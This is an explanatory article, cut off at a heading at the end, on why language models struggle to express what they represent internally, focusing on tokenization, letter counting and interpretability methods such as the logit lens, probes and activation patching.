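# When language models cannot put what they represent into tokens

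## How text becomes vectors and vectors become text

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes text as tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model can use only the tokens on a fixed list, called its vocabulary. According to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

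Between reading and writing tokens, a language model computes with vectors, which are long rows of numbers that can vary continuously. A vector may have no matching token in the model's vocabulary, and some of what it represents may not affect the next token. For example, a model may use a word fluently but get its letters wrong, or give a wrong count even though researchers can decode the right one from its vectors. Asked for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist, it may write one wrong emoji after another. Some models cannot repeat certain tokens, and some visual details have no name in any language. The output is wrong or missing in all these cases, but the information is lost at different points between input and output.

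### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the network receives it. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!". Tiktoken, the company's tokenizer software, splits this sentence into "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!" in the version for GPT-4o mini. Each space is attached to the word that follows it. The network receives only the tokens' numbers, which are 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. The common words stay whole, but the rare name is split into three pieces that match neither its syllables nor its meaning, instead of the more sensible "tik" and "token".

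Those borders come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words for machine translation. The adapted algorithm starts with single characters. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps for a preset number of merges. The final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. In the paper's toy example, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm learns to join "l" with "o", then "lo" with "w", and "e" with a word-final "r". It can then split "lower", which is not one of the training words, into "low" and "er".

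Frequent words therefore end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several. OpenAI's GPT-3 tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into "ant", "idis", "establishment", "arian" and "ism". The GPT-4o tokenizer produces six tokens because it also splits "establishment" into "est" and "ablishment", and neither tokenizer keeps the prefix "anti" as its own token.

No vocabulary has room for every character in every script, so tokenizers need another way to handle characters that are rare in the training text. Computers store text as bytes, almost always in an encoding called UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025, *UTF-8 Plumbing*). A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 can represent any text. Byte-level tokenizers, which OpenAI has used since GPT-2 and Meta since Llama 3, start merging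 from single bytes, so a token can begin or end in the middle of a character. Byte-fallback tokenizers, such as those of Google's Gemma 1 to 3, keep ordinary tokens to whole characters and use single-byte tokens only for text that the rest of the vocabulary doesn't cover.

Both designs produce tokens that represent only part of a character. The GPT-4o tokenizer splits 誕, the first character of the Japanese word for "birthday", into one token for its first two bytes and another for its third. Firestone and colleagues show that Gemma 3 encodes the "multiocular o", a letter found in one fifteenth-century manuscript, as three single-byte tokens.

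Emoji work the same way. The clapping-hands emoji consists of four bytes, F0 9F 91 8F. A byte-fallback tokenizer with no entry for this emoji writes it as four tokens. A byte-level tokenizer may need fewer, since most emoji begin with F0 9F and BPE merges frequent pairs. A skin tone is a second code after the one for the hands, and it adds four more bytes. In *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, Li, Meka and colleagues (2026) examined the tokenizers of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models and found that all of them could compose every official skin-toned emoji, though some tones, including dark, needed more tokens than others.

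A model has to generate such an emoji over several tokens, and the first token alone is not a complete character. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary containing partial characters can also generate byte sequences that don't form valid characters, which most software displays as a replacement sign (�). They encountered this problem in SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to obey a grammar. SynCode crashed on all 100 test items that asked for a single emoji when it checked output character by character, and on none after it was rewritten to check bytes.

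One string can also be spelled with different sequences of tokens. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) gives the example of "aaaa", which GPT-2's tokenizer turns into one token, although "aa" plus "aa" or "aaa" plus "a" would join back into the same text. A model that cannot produce a particular token may therefore still be able to write the same string with other tokens.

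### From tokens to the residual stream

Each token number selects one row from a learned table. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. In the largest version of GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each. Training gives similar embeddings to tokens that occur in similar contexts, so "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "democracy".

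The number 8251 does not encode the letters in "ikt". If the embedding of "ikt" carries any information about its spelling, the model must have learned it during training, from texts in which the spelling affected what came next. Barolo recalls that, until recently, language models would confidently miscount the r's in "strawberry".

From here on the model keeps one vector for each token position and revises it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Current models have from a dozen to more than a hundred layers, and each layer has two parts that read the stream and add something to it:

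h ← h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention moves information between positions. The model computes three vectors at each position, called the "query", "key" and "value". It then takes the dot product of each position's query with the key at that position and every earlier one (multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results). These dot products determine how much weight each corresponding value gets, and the weighted sum of the values goes into the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

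In "tiktoken is great!", the vector at " great" starts as the embedding of that token alone. Attention can then add information from "t", "ikt" and "oken", which is the only way the model can combine the pieces of the name at that position. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at " is" can draw on the three tokens before it but not on " great", because the model is trained to predict " great" from that position.

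Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, someone inspecting a much later layer may still find information that an early layer wrote, even if no later layer uses it.

### From the last vector to the next token

After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on content that models represent without writing it, sets out the usual operations: a normalization, a multiplication and the function softmax. Together they make

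p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream vector after the last layer. The function norm rescales it to a standard size, so that its direction matters and its raw length mostly does not. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, every row as long as h. Multiplying W_U by the rescaled vector gives one dot product per row. Each result is a logit, the raw score of one token, and it is high when the vector points in much the same direction as that token's row. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

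p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores sum to one. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

This step can only assign probabilities to tokens on the list, and those probabilities always sum to one. A vector that matches no row well still produces a complete distribution, so the model can decline to answer only by writing a refusal. The vector also has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens on the list, and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) showed that this prevents the model from producing some probability distributions.

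A sampling rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. More commonly, the program divides all logits by a number called the temperature, then draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. In the three-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 71% to 88%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 55%. Some programs also restrict the draw to the k most probable tokens, or to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents, since the right token may have been nearly as probable as the one picked. To get better evidence, researchers usually look at the logits or repeat the question many times.

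The program appends the chosen token to the text, the token's embedding enters the model at a new position, and the process repeats. Later positions can still attend to the vectors at earlier ones, so the content that produced a token remains available after the token is written. But the token is now part of the input, so the model has to continue from it even if the program sampled one that fits badly.

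### Three ways of looking inside

The logit lens applies the output step to the residual stream vector h_ℓ at an intermediate layer ℓ, computing softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)). This shows which tokens the output step would favour if the computation stopped at that layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2. In one example, the text breaks off after "GPT-3, an aut", and the correct continuation is "oregressive". The lens shows "oreceptor" at earlier layers, as if the word were "autoreceptor", and the correct ending only later. The method probably works because the layers add to the stream, so its directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. The lens does not show content that doesn't line up with any token, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable on some models,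 including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for properties that no single token names. They choose a property in advance, such as the number of r's in a word, run the model on many words with known counts, and record the vectors at one layer. A simple classifier or regression then learns to predict the count from the vector, typically as a weighted sum of its entries. If it also predicts well on words it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain the count in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the count. According to a teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, probe results may not reflect how the model performs its own task. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the vectors may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

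Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a vector by changing the vector and checking whether the output changes. It needs two runs of the same model, for example one with a prompt asking for the capital of France and one with a prompt asking for the capital of Italy. The researcher copies the vector at the word "France", at one chosen layer, into the same place in the run about Italy and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the vector carried something that the answer depends on. If the answer doesn't change, it did not depend on that vector at that layer, though another position may have held a second copy of the same information. Patching reveals less about what the vector represents, since a whole vector carries many things at once, so experimenters often combine it with a lens or a probe, or swap only part of the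 vector.

### What it would mean to express a representation faithfully

An output faithfully expresses an internal representation if it changes when the represented content changes and describes that content correctly. Either condition can hold without the other. A model that answered "three" to every question about letter counts would be right about the r's in "strawberry", but its answer would not depend on anything inside it. A model whose answer was always one higher than the count in its vectors would meet the first condition but not the second. An output can be faithful even if the content it expresses is false.

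An unfaithful or unhelpful answer can arise in four ways.

A model may be unable to put something into tokens because it never represented it in the first place. If a model never learned how a token is spelled, its vectors don't contain the spelling, and changing the output step would not help. Researchers test this mainly with the letters inside ordinary tokens and with glitch tokens, which make a model behave abnormally, usually because they appeared rarely or never in the training text.

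A model can also represent the content internally without using it in the answer. The evidence for this is that a probe recovers the correct value at some layer while the model writes a wrong one, and that changing the represented value by patching leaves the answer the same. Counting tasks can test for this because the correct number is known for every item.

The content can also reach the output step when no single token in the vocabulary fits it. Most ideas have no token of their own, and a model spells them out with several. The stricter case is content that no sequence of tokens expresses, or none short enough to be useful. The seahorse emoji tests this for a symbol missing from Unicode, and visual details without a name test it for perception.

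Finally, the model may hold a false belief and express it accurately. A "belief" here is only a representation that guides the model's answers as if it were true. If a model represents the seahorse emoji as existing and says that it exists, its answer is wrong about Unicode but accurately expresses what its vectors represent. The opening "yes" in the seahorse case is the test for such a belief. The failed attempts to write the emoji afterward may have a different cause.

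## What models know about the letters inside their tokens

A language model asked how many r's are in "strawberry" has to answer without seeing any letters. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so unless the model has memorized the answer, it needs to know which letters those three tokens contain. Small changes in how the word is written can also change the tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen forms of "strawberry", some with capital letters and some with a space or punctuation mark in front. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 distinct tokens to cover them, and the model has to learn the spelling of each one.

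The tokens still determine the answer, as Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves. Let #_r(x) be the number of r's in a string x. If the tokens z_1 to z_n join up to form x, then

#_r(x) = #_r(z_1) + #_r(z_2) + … + #_r(z_n)

This holds because joining tokens only places them side by side, so each r in the word lies in exactly one token. "Str" has one r, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, for a total of three. Any other split gives the same total, including the one GPT-4o's tokenizer produces, "st", "raw" and "berry" (0 + 1 + 2 = 3). The proof covers ASCII characters, which take up one byte each and so can't be split between tokens. It would fail for 誕, which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits between two tokens.

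A model could therefore count letters with a lookup table that records how many times each letter appears in each token. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an alphabet of 26 letters, the table would have 2.6 million entries. To count a letter in a word, the model would add up that letter's entries for the tokens in the word. Boman's argument shows that tokenization doesn't destroy the information needed to count letters. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model has learned such a table and can add the entries correctly.

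### How a model learns spelling it never sees

Researchers first looked for spelling in the embeddings. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to write out a token's letters from its embedding alone. After training on 32,000 tokens from GPT-2 Medium, the probe spelled 32.9% of unseen tokens exactly. It spelled none when given random vectors instead. Some of this success came from related words, since a probe that has seen "dog" can guess "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed related words from the training set, the score fell to 16.5%.

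Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used an easier task, in which the probe only predicted whether a token contains a given letter. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they reported an F1 score (a combined measure of missed letters and false alarms) of 93.7, where chance is about 50. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, dispute this number because they read a graph in the earlier paper as showing that it applies only to the letter z. They measured 88.0% accuracy over the whole alphabet. They also noticed that a probe can score well just by detecting long tokens, which are more likely to contain any given letter. When they matched token lengths, accuracy was 84.0%. The embeddings clearly contain information about letters, but a model that relied on them alone would often miscount.

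Some of this knowledge probably comes from inconsistent tokenization. GPT's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space, but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one. The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald argue that learning the spelling helps a model treat these sequences as the same word. They estimated that a large sample of text contains over 200 different tokenizations of a long word like "dictionary", counting inflected forms and misspellings. A model that recognizes adverbs can also often guess that they contain a y, since about 85% of English adverbs do, compared with 12% of all words.

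Sato and Sasano tested such explanations by training small models on altered text. A model trained on ordinary web text scored 66.7% on their letter probe. They then replaced letters at random throughout the text, so that no word kept a stable spelling. On this text, a model with whole-word tokens scored 50.0%, which is chance, but one with BPE tokens still scored 58.2%. The order of BPE merges explains the difference. If the tokenizer joins "b" with "c" before it joins "c" with "d", "abcd" tends to split into "a" and "bcd". Otherwise, it tends to split into "ab" and "cd". A token's letters therefore affect which tokens appear next to it, even in meaningless text.

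English spelling rules had a larger effect. Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80.3% on blocks from inside words and 50.1% on blocks that begin words. A block inside a word has to fit the letters before it, so its use across many words reveals its letters. The models in these experiments were small, and the training text may have included word lists that state spellings, so the mix of causes could differ in a large model.

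Larger models can spell well when they write the letters one by one. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters three examples of spelled-out words, then asked each to spell a single token. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of 19,724 tokens without a mistake, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 58.9% of its own set. The embeddings contain much less of the spelling. In three of the four models, a probe recovered the first letter from the embedding over 80% of the time, but it did steadily worse on later letters.

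Hiraoka and Inui then applied the same kind of probe to the later layers while the models were spelling. In Llama 3 8B, the probe's accuracy rose sharply at about 45% of the way through the network, and near the end it could predict almost every letter. Its task was easier because the model had already written the preceding letters, and predicting the "k" in "token" after "t o" is easier than naming the third letter without them. Much of what a model knows about spelling thus seems to be stored in the weights of its layers, which reconstruct the spelling as the model writes it. A model that has to give a letter count immediately can't use this knowledge in the same way.

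### Counting a letter and locating it

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, tested how well models answer questions about the letters in a string without writing out intermediate steps. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a general text collection and asked models to count a given letter, count the distinct letters, or give the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. The prompt instructed them to reply with only a number. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier because the analysis required tokenizers that the researchers could inspect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

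| Model | Count a letter | Count distinct letters | Find first occurrence | Find last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 47 | 43 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81 | 45 | 54 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79 | 52 | 29 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 57 | 58 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 43 | 34 | 21 |
| Average | 77 | 48 | 44 | 32 |

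The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks, and the only one a model can solve by adding up one number per token. To count distinct letters, a model needs to know which letters each token contains and which of them repeat. "Str", "aw" and "berry" have 3, 2 and 4 distinct letters, but the whole word has 8 rather than 9 because the "r" occurs in two of the tokens. To locate the "e", the model needs the lengths of "str" and "aw" and the letter's position in "berry".

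Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of the words. When models counted a letter, accuracy correlated most strongly with the true count (−0.31 on average), meaning models made more mistakes when the letter occurred more often. The correlation was weaker for word length (−0.21) and almost absent for the number of tokens (−0.05). GPT-4o followed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.34 for the true count, −0.10 for length and 0.01 for the number of tokens.

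When models had to locate a letter, the number of tokens again had almost no effect, but the length of the token containing the letter mattered. For GPT-4o, this length was the strongest predictor, at −0.25 for first occurrences and −0.26 for last ones. A longer token has more positions where the letter could be, and the input doesn't mark them.

These correlations are modest, and guessing habits may explain some of them. A model that always answered "1" would be right whenever the letter occurs once, so its errors would rise with the true count without its counting anything. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly gave one fixed count, typically "1", and that several models released in 2024 scored near the 33% expected from random answers.

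### Why studies disagree about tokenization

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) concluded that tokenization severely limits counting. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked it to count one of the letters. In some prompts the letters ran together, so the tokenizer merged them, and in others quotation marks and commas kept each letter in its own token. For strings of 10 to 20 letters, the model counted the a's correctly in 45.7% of the merged strings and 96.8% of the separated ones when it reasoned in writing. When it had to answer directly, the scores were 30.1% and 50.7%. For direct answers on strings of 20 to 30 letters, separation made almost no difference (15.1% against 15.8%).

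Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked models about 500 English words and changed the tokenization so that each letter was a separate token. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, and they took this to refute the tokenization explanation. They also found that models could still judge whether a film review was positive when they received it as single letters, which they read as evidence of character-level reasoning. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) explains that result differently, reporting that models given single letters rebuild the words internally and work with those. This may also be why separate letters help so little with counting, since the model converts them back into the units it was trained on.

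In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), Fu, Ferrando and colleagues had eight models count every letter in 10,000 unaltered words. Even the best, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. A word's frequency made no difference. Errors correlated weakly with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model) and much more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). Fu and colleagues concluded that models can recognize letters but have trouble counting them.

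The results are compatible if counting requires two abilities: recalling which letters are in each token and adding them up. Tokenization creates the need for recall. Separating the letters made a large difference for Zhang and colleagues because they used meaningless strings, whose tokens a model has had little reason to learn to spell, and because written reasoning helped with the addition. Xu and Ma removed the need for recall, but models still had to add. Fu and colleagues used words from ordinary text, where recall is easier and repeated letters cause most of the trouble. Token count is a poor measure of how hard recall is, because a word with few tokens may have long ones. A wrong answer doesn't prove that either ability is missing, since probes have found the correct count inside models that answer wrongly.

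The evidence suggests that tokenization makes questions about letters harder, especially questions about their position, but that removing it from the input doesn't make a model trained on tokens count letters reliably.

### Adding spelling to the embeddings

Another approach is to give the model the letters during training. Rabe and colleagues changed only the embedding step. Besides the usual vector for each token, their model learns 256 vectors, one for each possible byte, and combines those that make up the token:

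e_chars = (1/α) Σ_i RoPE(b_i, i)

e_bee = (e_tok + e_chars) / 2

Here b_i is the vector for the token's i-th byte, and the sum covers at most 16 bytes. RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates each vector by an amount that depends on the byte's position, so "tar" and "rat" get different sums. The constant α keeps the spelling part about as large as the ordinary embedding e_tok. The rest of the network stays the same, and the extra computation is negligible.

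Rabe and colleagues trained models of up to about 800 million parameters with and without the change, on the same data in the same order. With the change, the largest model's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither version could reverse a word; asked for "wheat" backwards, both wrote "wheat". On the strawberry question, the standard model answered 2 and the modified one 3, though this was a single prompt. Even the modified models remained poor at letter tasks, so having the spelling in the input is not enough at this size.

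The change also made the models slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Rabe and colleagues estimate that a standard model would need about 8% more computation to match them. Itzhak and Levy saw no such benefit in 2021, when they put spelling into the embeddings only at the start of training. Most of the gain Rabe and colleagues found doesn't depend on the letters being right. The test loss (a measure of prediction error) fell from 2.912 to 2.897 with the correct spellings, and to 2.901 when they gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random. They didn't report letter-counting scores for the shuffled version.

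### How recent models do

By late 2025 the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly. On November 16, 2025, Rabe and colleagues tried variants of it on ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini, and quickly found some that produced wrong answers. Gemini miscounted when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis. Made-up words and other misspellings also led to errors. They published a selection from a few attempts, so the examples don't give an error rate.

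The same researchers present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. This would explain why a model can answer the famous question but fail on a close variant, since a memorized "three" is wrong if the variant has an extra r. The evidence is indirect because a chat does not reveal the training data. A model could also have learned the answer from the many web pages that discuss the question, without its developer intending it. Either way, a correct answer about "strawberry" is now weak evidence that a model can count letters.

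*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open-weight models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, on a wider range of tasks. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the study left out the much larger models that leading companies offer. The closest tasks to counting a letter, which was not tested, were giving the length of a string and saying whether it contains a certain letter. Models with at least 27 billion parameters mostly scored above 90% on these and two other simple tasks after seeing four examples. Larger models did much better. The Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave the correct length 70%, 88% and 96% of the time.

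Without examples or written reasoning, accuracy on the length of English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With written reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are also usually longer, so the drop can't be attributed to tokenization alone. A better test compares English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces (1.9 characters per token on average, against 3.2). Across all tasks, Larni and colleagues found a significant difference in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Shorter tokens seem to help, but in most comparisons the effect was too small to detect. Typical errors were off by one. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave the length of "undeclared" as 11 instead of 10.

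Written reasoning did not always improve the answers. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without it on the simple tasks. Reasoning helped Qwen3.6 27B recognize palindromes when the prompt had no examples, but lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt had four. Every model did poorly when asked to copy out the text between two given character positions in a passage of 200 to 500 words, and the best succeeded 6.75% of the time. This task requires keeping track of thousands of characters, and a small error in the length of any token shifts the count for everything after it.

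### Spelling the word out, or running code

For short words, writing out the letters avoids most of the difficulty. When a model writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter becomes a separate token and returns to the model as input. The model can then compare each letter with "r" instead of having to recall which letters "berry" contains. It can also write a running total after each letter. Zhang and colleagues explain that this helps because a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. Once the total is written down, the next pass through the network only has to update it. With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored close to 100% on Xu and Ma's counting tasks in 2024.

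The method works only if the model spells the word correctly. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reproduces a reasoning text in which a model first calls "strawberry" an 8-letter word and spells it s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r. It then spells the word correctly but says it has 9 letters, and it reaches 10 only after numbering the letters. Meaningless strings are harder to spell, which is consistent with GPT-4o mini's score of 45.7% on strings of a's and b's merged into multi-letter tokens, even when it reasoned in writing.

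Training a model on counting examples is a less dependable solution. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count occurrences of a given letter, its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting distinct letters fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

A model can count the letters in a word without knowing its spelling by writing code. It can write the Python expression `"strawberry".count("r")` by copying the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". The tokenizer joins them back into text, and Python counts the characters. Xu and Ma found that models specialized in programming solved the counting tasks perfectly when asked for Python code but failed when they answered in words. The model still has to copy the string exactly, including any misspelling, and it needs a program to run the code and return the result.

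## Where a correct count is lost before the answer

When a model miscounts, it may never have computed the right number, or it may have computed it and written a different one. Several studies from 2026 support the second explanation, because a probe can recover the correct count from the vectors of a model that answers wrongly. The studies disagree about what happens to the count afterwards. Even when a probe finds the correct count, the model may not have been using it.

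### Letter counts that a probe can recover

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, covers base and chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the model's answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing among the three, or always giving the same one, scores 33%.

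The base models scored close to that level, because Qwen and Gemma gave their usual answer of "1" and Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Most chat versions alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes, one for each letter at each layer, to predict how often the letter occurs in a word, and tested them on held-out words. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were more than 90% accurate on single tokens in the early layers. Accuracy stayed above 80% at the last token of the word, where the model has to combine the counts from all the word's tokens, but fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. The other models had similar results at the end of the word. The probes reportedly worked even when the model answered incorrectly,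 but the study gives no separate accuracy for those cases.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the models' 33%. The probes also had to recognize words that lack the letter, and they covered higher counts only if at least 1,000 words were available. For a letter that rarely occurs twice in a word, the probe only had to tell zero from one, so a guess would be right half the time. Still, accuracy is high for most letters. Datta and colleagues describe the loss between the word and the end of the prompt as moderate, and they locate the main failure in the last layers.

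### Suppression in the last layers

To find where the answer goes wrong, they applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers per model and measured a gap:

Δ_p = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

They treated any growth in this gap as suppression of the correct answer. The table shows how much each part of the network added to the gap on average, in percentage points of probability.

| Part of the network | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
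|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The effects varied widely between prompts, though the gap usually grew. Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers override a correct count with a default answer, which is "1" for Qwen and a near-random number for Llama.

The choice of prompts weakens this conclusion. Every prompt ended in a wrong answer, so the gap between the wrong answer's probability and the correct one's had to be positive at the end. At earlier layers, the lens does not yet favor numbers, so both probabilities and the gap are close to zero. The gap therefore had to open somewhere in the later layers, even if the model never had a correct count to suppress. It also grows if the wrong answer gains probability while the correct one loses none. Comparing these prompts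 with correctly answered ones would show whether the last layers behave differently when the model is wrong.

The second line of evidence is activation patching, from prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" into prompts such as "The number of a's in ada is". The researchers scored how far the first prompt's answer returned:

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

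Here Δ is the logit of the first prompt's correct answer minus the average logit of its two strongest rivals. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the model's preference for that answer, and a negative score means the patch weakened that preference further. No attention layer had a large effect. Effects of less than 5% were scattered over many layers, so no single component seems to carry the count from the word to the answer.

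Datta and colleagues cite an attention head in Qwen2.5-3B with a negative score of 10% to 15% as further evidence of suppression in the final layer. However, they place this head in layer 32 of 36. They also kept only pairs in which the model favored the correct answer to the first prompt, so the patching results come from prompts the model could handle, unlike the lens results, which come from prompts it got wrong.

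### Counting ten apples

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) used a task that requires no knowledge of spelling. The prompt asks how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Each "apple" is a single token in all five models tested, so the model only has to count tokens. The table shows the answers, and the correct answer is 10 in every column.

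| Model | Ten apples, separated by spaces | Ten apples, separated by commas | Ten different words, separated by spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | unclear | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The result for Qwen2.5 1.5B is unclear because Venkatesh's results table lists the comma version as correct, but according to the later analysis, no separator helped this model. Ten repeated runs gave identical answers, but this adds no evidence because the program always picked the most probable token.

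Small changes to the prompt could produce the right answer. Llama 3.2 3B answered 10 when line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples, and when the question began with "How many times". Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 for ten cats or ten X's but 10 for ten zeros or ten ones. The wrong answers depend on the form of the prompt, so they don't show a general inability to count to ten.

Venkatesh trained probes to predict the count from the vector at the last token of the prompt, using lists of 3 to 15 apples. In Llama 3.2 1B, R², the share of the variation in the count that a probe explains, was above 0.99 from the first layer on. At the layers where the wrong answers became fixed, R² was 0.997 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.95 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.977 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

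The logit lens then showed which step introduced each wrong answer. In all three failing models, it was an MLP late in the network: layer 14 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, layer 26 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, and layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Venkatesh concludes that this MLP overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

The lens does not show this in Llama 3.2 1B. The most probable number is 12 before the MLP and 8 after it, so the MLP replaces one wrong number with another. The lens also shows 12 for every list length tested between 7 and 15 words, so it does not track the count. Venkatesh replies that 10 remains among the five most probable tokens but cannot overtake 8. That is weak evidence, because a small number like 10 is a plausible answer to any question of this kind.

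Llama 3.2 3B fits the claim better. With ten apples, the lens shows 10 before the MLP in layer 26 and 14 after it. Venkatesh also disabled this MLP by setting its output to zero and, separately, by replacing its output with the average over lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | Lens before the MLP | Lens after the MLP | Answer with output set to zero | Answer with average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
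| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

The lens also shows 10 for lists of 11 and 12 apples, so the MLP may be replacing a rough estimate that happens to be right when there are ten. With seven apples, the same MLP changes an incorrect 6 to a correct 7.

Both ways of disabling the MLP raised the logit of the correct answer relative to the wrong one at every list length tested, so the MLP does contribute to the error. Replacing its output with the average also produced correct answers for 9 and 11 apples, but neither method restored the answer 10 for ten apples. In Llama 3.2 1B, setting the output of the layer 14 MLP to zero left the answer at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 apples and changed it to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. If the MLP were only masking a correct count, disabling it should have produced the correct answer. This isn't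 conclusive, because later layers may depend on other things the MLP does.

The two Qwen models that correctly count ten apples fail when a banana replaces one apple. In Qwen2.5 3B, the banana gets more than 1.5 times as much attention as the average apple in 10 of the 36 layers. Venkatesh interprets this as the model detecting the anomaly without using it in the answer. But a model can attend strongly to an unusual word without computing that nine apples remain.

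### What else a probe could be reading

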